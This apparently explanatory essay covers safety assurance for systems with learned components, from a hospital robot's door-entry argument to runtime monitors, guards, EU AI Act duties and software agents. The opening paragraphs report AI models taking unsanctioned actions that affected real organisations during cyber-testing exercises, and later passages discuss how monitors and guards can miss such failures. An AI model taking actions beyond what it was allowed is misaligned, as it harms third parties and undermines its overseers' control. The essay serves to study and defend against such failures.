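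A failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of AISI's exercises, or 21%. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's figure covers many models and exercises, including runs where a model could have reached the internet but may never have tried. Neither figure gives the chance that a model will mistake a real system it encounters for a simulated one. To estimate that, researchers would have to count all encounters with real systems, including those where the model recognised the system as real and stopped.

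The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search provides much better evidence than the first, but if Claude shares the weaknesses of the models it reviews, it could overlook an incident for the same reason they caused it.

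Cases selected for failure can mislead engineers about warning signs. An investigator who read only the logs of fatal crashes might find many in which an object's label kept changing, and propose that a car should stop whenever this happens. Suppose a car tracks 10,000 objects a day and the labels of 2% keep changing. It would stop 200 times a day, nearly always unnecessarily, and frequent sudden stops also cause collisions. To foresee this problem, the investigator would need the logs of ordinary drives, which show how often labels keep changing when nothing goes wrong.

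## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A proof about a robot's control program, a test of its door detector and a log of its ordinary trips each support a different claim about the robot. Whoever puts the robot into service has to decide whether these claims together justify relying on it. Engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, which divides a claim about the system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

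*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of a safety argument for heating system software. The main claim is that the system is safe at all times. Simulation supports a subclaim that the control function is safe, testing supports a subclaim that the monitoring function is safe, and a formal proof supports a subclaim that the two functions are independent.

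### An argument about open doors

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its delivery robot enters only open doors. No evidence can show that the robot will never make a mistake, so the hospital sets a limit of one attempt to drive through a closed door per 10,000 entries. The robot has a camera with a door detector. It also has an ultrasonic sensor that cuts power to the wheels if something solid blocks the doorway.

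| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot enters only if the detector reported "open" in the last two seconds | Proof about the control program | Every image carries the right time | The software gives an old image a new time |
| The detector wrongly reports "open" before at most one entry in 1,000 | People checked 3,000 doors the robot was about to enter and found no mistake | Doors in service resemble the tested doors | The hospital installs a glass door |
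| A door seldom closes in the two seconds after a report | In a log of door movements, an open door had a 5% chance of closing in any minute | People still use the doors in the same way | The hospital fits doors that close automatically |
| The ultrasonic sensor stops the robot at 99 of 100 closed doors | 300 trials at closed doors without a failure | Speed and floor grip match the trials | A cleaner polishes the floor and the wheels slide |
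| The sensor works when the camera has misled the robot | Analysis of shared causes, and trials at doors that fooled the detector | The analysis covers every important shared cause | One power fault freezes the camera image and disables the sensor |

The camera alone would not meet the limit. The detector may be wrong before 10 of every 10,000 entries, and a door that closes in 5% of minutes will close within two seconds of a report about 17 times in 10,000. Together, these could lead the robot to try to enter a closed door up to 27 times in 10,000. If the ultrasonic sensor misses one closed door in 100, independently of the camera, the rate falls to about one in 37,000. But if a shared cause makes the sensor fail in one of every ten cases where the robot needs it, the rate is 2.7 in 10,000, nearly three times the limit. The argument therefore depends heavily on the subclaim about shared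 causes, which is the hardest to test. The two test results each give 95% confidence, so the hospital can be only 90% confident that both limits hold.

New information can defeat a subclaim in two ways. If a nurse finds a closed door that the detector reports as open, this is evidence that the subclaim is false. If the hospital learns that the testers used the robot's own log to decide which doors were open, the subclaim may still be true, but the hospital has lost its reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong assurance case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. They want critics to challenge a case before anyone relies on it.

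The main claim may also leave out something important. A robot that enters only open doors could still hit a patient standing in one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about the environment among the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering a system. Once engineers have the right requirement, they must show that the specification, here "enter only after a recent report of 'open'", is enough to meet it under the stated assumptions, and that the program follows the specification. They must also show that nothing else in the software, such as a test routine in the motor library that turns the wheels, can do harm.

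### Trusting learned components or limiting reliance on them

The hospital's argument relies on the neural network only for an error rate of one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to deciding how much a safety case may rely on such a component. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions on its behaviour. In the dependability perspective, they rely on learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler ones that they can fully understand. Many real designs combine the two.

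Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective, mainly because dangerous systems require low failure rates. In their rough scale, weak assurance supports a failure rate of about one in 1,000, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion. They think nobody understands a large neural network well enough to claim strong assurance for it. Engineers faced a similar problem when they built critical systems with commercial software of unknown quality, and dealt with it in much the same way.

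This approach works best when checking for danger does not require recognising objects. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position and override the learned pilot if the aircraft is about to leave that airspace, regardless of what the pilot has inferred. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a check possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track has much less need to recognise pedestrians than one on a public street.

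### What different guards can support

A guard on a shared road has to know where the other road users are. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs for this situation in the June 2025 version of their report.

| Design | Their assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning without a guard | Not assured | Nothing limits the effect of an error |
| A guard that checks planned actions against the planner's world model | Not assurable | If an object is missing from the model, the guard cannot protect it |
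| A guard with a separate world model, built by different learned perception software | Not assurable | Without cross-checks, neither model is known to be accurate |
| Different perception systems that build one world model for both planner and guard | Weakly assured | The systems are unlikely to make all the same errors |
| A design from this table plus a conventionally engineered backup | Assured | The backup does not depend on learned perception |

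A guard with its own world model rates below one that shares a model with the planner, even though Bloomfield and Rushby expect separate models to improve safety. They argue that nobody can show how large the improvement is, and that disagreements between the models cause false alarms. The "weakly assured" rating for a single model depends on how well engineers combine the sources.

Weak assurance can be enough for a layer between the planner and the backup. Nuclear power stations, for example, often have three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant if it leaves that range. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The limitation system makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent.

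Suppose a car's planner chooses a dangerous manoeuvre on one trip in 1,000. If the middle layer prevents 90% of these, the backup brakes on one trip in 10,000. If it prevents half, the backup brakes on one trip in 2,000. Passengers would notice the difference, but engineers can avoid relying on either figure by designing the backup to handle all the dangerous manoeuvres without the middle layer.

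The backup has its own drawbacks. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses automatic emergency braking, which can use radar and simple rules. It may brake for no reason, brake harder than necessary, or cause a rear-end collision. The planner must also allow for it, and may have to give up a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the brakes.

A backup protects only against the dangers it can detect. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not help in side-on collisions at junctions. They also mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. The "assured" rating in the table therefore holds only if engineers can show that the backup covers the relevant dangers. One reply is that accidents have many causes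 but a car has few emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving. A backup would then not need to identify the cause, but engineers would still have to show that it chooses the right response.

### Narrow operating domains

Engineers can make a backup less crude by designing it for fewer situations. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term micro-ODD for a very narrow operational design domain, such as forward collisions on motorways below 80 mph. A car in slow traffic could use radar and emergency braking. On a fast road, it could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow down earlier and more gently.

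The car then needs a detector that recognises the current situation and switches on the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without machine learning, or with a learned component that engineers can justify trusting. But if the detector is wrong, the car may use a sound backup in a situation that the backup was not designed for. The backups also have to cover every situation the car will meet, including transitions between situations.

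The hospital could divide its building in the same way. In the old wing, where all the doors are wooden, the robot could enter doorways at walking pace. In the new wing, it could stop at every doorway and test it by touch. The robot could reliably identify its wing from radio beacons, but they would not detect a glass door newly installed in the old wing. The division is useful only while all the old wing's doors are wooden, so the hospital would need to monitor that assumption too.

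### The argument for assured perception

Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective think that engineers can justify relying on learned perception directly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several research groups that propose adapting traditional methods to do this. Engineers would state what the perception system must recognise, identify the hazards, collect training data that cover them, and train the network with well-regarded tools. An advantage of this approach is that a system with good perception can detect danger earlier than a simple backup and respond more gently.

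The evidence for this view comes mainly from narrow tasks. Researchers have formally verified some properties of lane detection, as well as small neural networks with few inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that conventional software can also detect lanes. They add that methods for guaranteeing that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer do not yet scale to a self-driving car's object detector. Such a guarantee would not be enough anyway, because a network can give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered version of an image.

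It is easier to support the more modest claim that a perception component's output has certain properties under stated conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each perception component a contract that states the conditions it needs, such as a certain sensor quality, and the properties its output should then have. If the conditions fail or the uncertainty is too large, the component would report "unknown" instead of naming an object. The paper points to recent work that uses conformal prediction to set error bounds that vary with the situation. Engineers could include such bounds in a contract.

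A door detector with this contract could be wrong about some doors, as long as it was right often enough under the stated conditions and detected when they no longer held. This helps with darkness or a dirty lens, which the robot can measure, but not with a glass door that looks exactly like an open doorway. The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether such contracts would make a whole vehicle safe.

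Bloomfield and Rushby call assured perception an important long-term goal and suggest that prediction-based perception might achieve it, so they disagree with the other side mainly about what engineers can justify today. The two perspectives hardly differ for a robot that is allowed to be wrong once in 1,000 sightings, since direct testing is feasible at that level. But the evidence for assured perception is far from sufficient for a car that must avoid fatal errors for hundreds of millions of miles.

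### Monitoring the assumptions

An assurance case that is sound when the hospital accepts it can fail a month later because an assumption has become false. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, developed a way to detect when this happens for software that engineers have verified by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach in a model of its environment.

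The main example is a cruise control that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Each fact can be true or false, so there are 16 possible combinations every time the software checks its surroundings. With no assumptions about which combinations occur, model checking took 12 minutes and covered 7,378 states. Two assumptions reduced this to under five minutes and 2,947 states: the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. For a simulated Mars rover with more facts to consider, the checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them.

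The team next changed the cruise control so that it always obeyed the driver. A driver who kept accelerating in dangerous conditions could now prevent the car from ever braking, so the safety property was no longer true in general. The program still passed the check because the property was true under the assumption that drivers never do this. In a driving simulator, the team could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe.

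Ferrando and colleagues therefore generate a monitor from the same description of the environment that the model checker used. In the simulator, the monitor raised an error at the moment the car accelerated unsafely, which showed that the car had entered a state the proof did not cover. The monitor took about half a millisecond to process each event. But it only reports the problem, so a car in service would also need a failsafe system to respond.

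This monitor checks what the software perceives, which may differ from what is true. If a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate, the driver's action appears to fit the assumption and the monitor raises no alert. The hospital robot has the same problem. It could detect doors that move faster than expected from the log, but it would need a message from the maintenance staff to learn about a glass door that it cannot distinguish from an open doorway.

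Monitors can also track less critical claims to warn of trouble before an accident. Safety engineers call such measures safety performance indicators. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong. The hospital could count how often the ultrasonic sensor stops its robot. The robot's assurance case allows for about 27 stops at closed doors in 10,000 entries, so 100 stops would show that one of the case's figures is wrong, even if the robot never hit a door.

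### Updating the case during operation

Some evidence doesn't exist until a system is running. ENTRUST, a method developed by Calinescu and colleagues, leaves marked gaps for this evidence in the assurance case. Before deployment, engineers verify the controller and fill in the parts of the case that do not depend on operating conditions. During operation, the controller measures those conditions, chooses a configuration, checks it against the requirements and adds the result to the case. It repeats this after every significant change and keeps the old versions of the case, so that auditors can see why the system acted as it did.

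The engineers tested ENTRUST on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres it travelled, the vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors could use no more than 120 joules. If the controller could not find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, it had to stop the vehicle. The engineers proved before deployment that it would always do so.

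At first the vehicle used sensors 2 and 3 and travelled at 2.8 metres a second. Then sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller checked 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, replaced sensor 3 with sensor 1, and increased the speed to 3.2 metres a second. With the old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. In further simulations with three to six sensors, the controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did.

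The updated case is only as reliable as the information the controller receives. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the underlying vehicle works correctly and that its requirements are right. In the example, the controller monitored only how often each sensor took a measurement. If a sensor had kept its normal rate but begun to give wrong values, this would not have triggered a new check, and the case would still have included the claim that the vehicle met its requirements. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) reviews several other methods with changing assurance cases, and notes that the changing part of the case serves different purposes in different methods.

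When an assumption fails, the system also needs a safe action that does not depend on that assumption. The underwater vehicle can stop and wait for an operator, but a car on a motorway may cause a crash by stopping. Ma and colleagues propose that before each action, a machine check that its observations are recent, its model applies to the situation, and a backup action is still possible. A separate safety filter would then accept, change or reject the planned action. The backup check matters most before a step that the machine cannot undo. For example, a car that detects halfway across a junction that its model is wrong may no longer have a safe place to stop.

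### Testing, monitoring and learning under current rules

Standards and laws require evidence about a system's performance, not proof that each run-time belief is true. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor cannot recognise an object. Developers must test the vehicle in known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these experiments are often massive but still incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives more specific guidance on AI components in vehicles, including their training data and safety argument.

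Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifetime. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider has to justify why a given error rate is acceptable.

Monitoring duties begin once the system is in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data and use it to evaluate whether the systems still comply with the Act. A provider could meet this duty by studying records after the event. The article does not require the system itself to check a belief before acting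 on it.

The AI Act deals separately with systems that continue to learn in service. Under Article 15, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This would cover a door detector that retrains on its own mistaken guesses. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. The rules are less clear about a program that leaves its neural network unchanged but stores new rules about its environment, as EvoBelief does. A robot that only marks a door as open on its map is making an inference, and few engineers would call that learning.

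The three technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment moved the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Articles 15 and 72 do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

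### Agents with no fixed operating domain

A hospital can list the doors its robot will encounter, but a company selling a general-purpose software agent cannot list everything its customers will ask it to do. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as a basic obstacle, because engineers who do not know where a system will operate cannot identify its specific hazards. Narrowing the system's job reduces the difficulty. In one of their examples, a medical advice application does not need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can block such requests.

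Some conventional guards also work for agents. For example, the operator of an office agent that pays invoices can limit each payment to £200, allow payments only to listed suppliers, and block access to other networks. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the agent believes, just as a navigation system can keep an aircraft inside its airspace. A working network block would have protected the real organisations in Anthropic's incidents.

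Such limits do not stop a permitted action that rests on a false belief. For example, the agent could still pay £150 for a delivery that never arrived. To prevent this, a guard would have to compare the invoice with the order and with a delivery record that the agent cannot edit. If no such record exists, the guard would need to interpret emails or photographs, which brings back the problem of assured perception.

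The 2026 proposals for physical machines partly apply to agents. Zheng and colleagues want large general-purpose models to act as assistants whose output other software checks, instead of controlling a machine directly. Under their idea of a contract, an agent that reports "delivery confirmed" would also have to state which record it had read and when, and it would have to report "unknown" if the record was unavailable. Their design also includes a verified controller that takes over from the learned one in an emergency. For an office agent, the equivalent is often to do nothing, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so its operator would need a tested way to restore the old version.

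Ma and colleagues advise gathering more evidence or waiting before an irreversible step. This advice suits software agents well, since they can often easily reread a file before deleting it. However, both proposals concern physical systems, and neither tests the idea on office software.

An operator could also divide an agent's work into narrow domains, such as paying listed suppliers or answering customers' emails, and make a separate assurance case for each. But actions that are safe in their own domain can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent permitted to read confidential contracts and to email customers might quote a contract to the wrong customer because it has confused two companies with similar names. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious accidents come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as intended. With 20 permitted actions, there are 190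 pairs to examine, as well as longer sequences and the beliefs that connect the actions.
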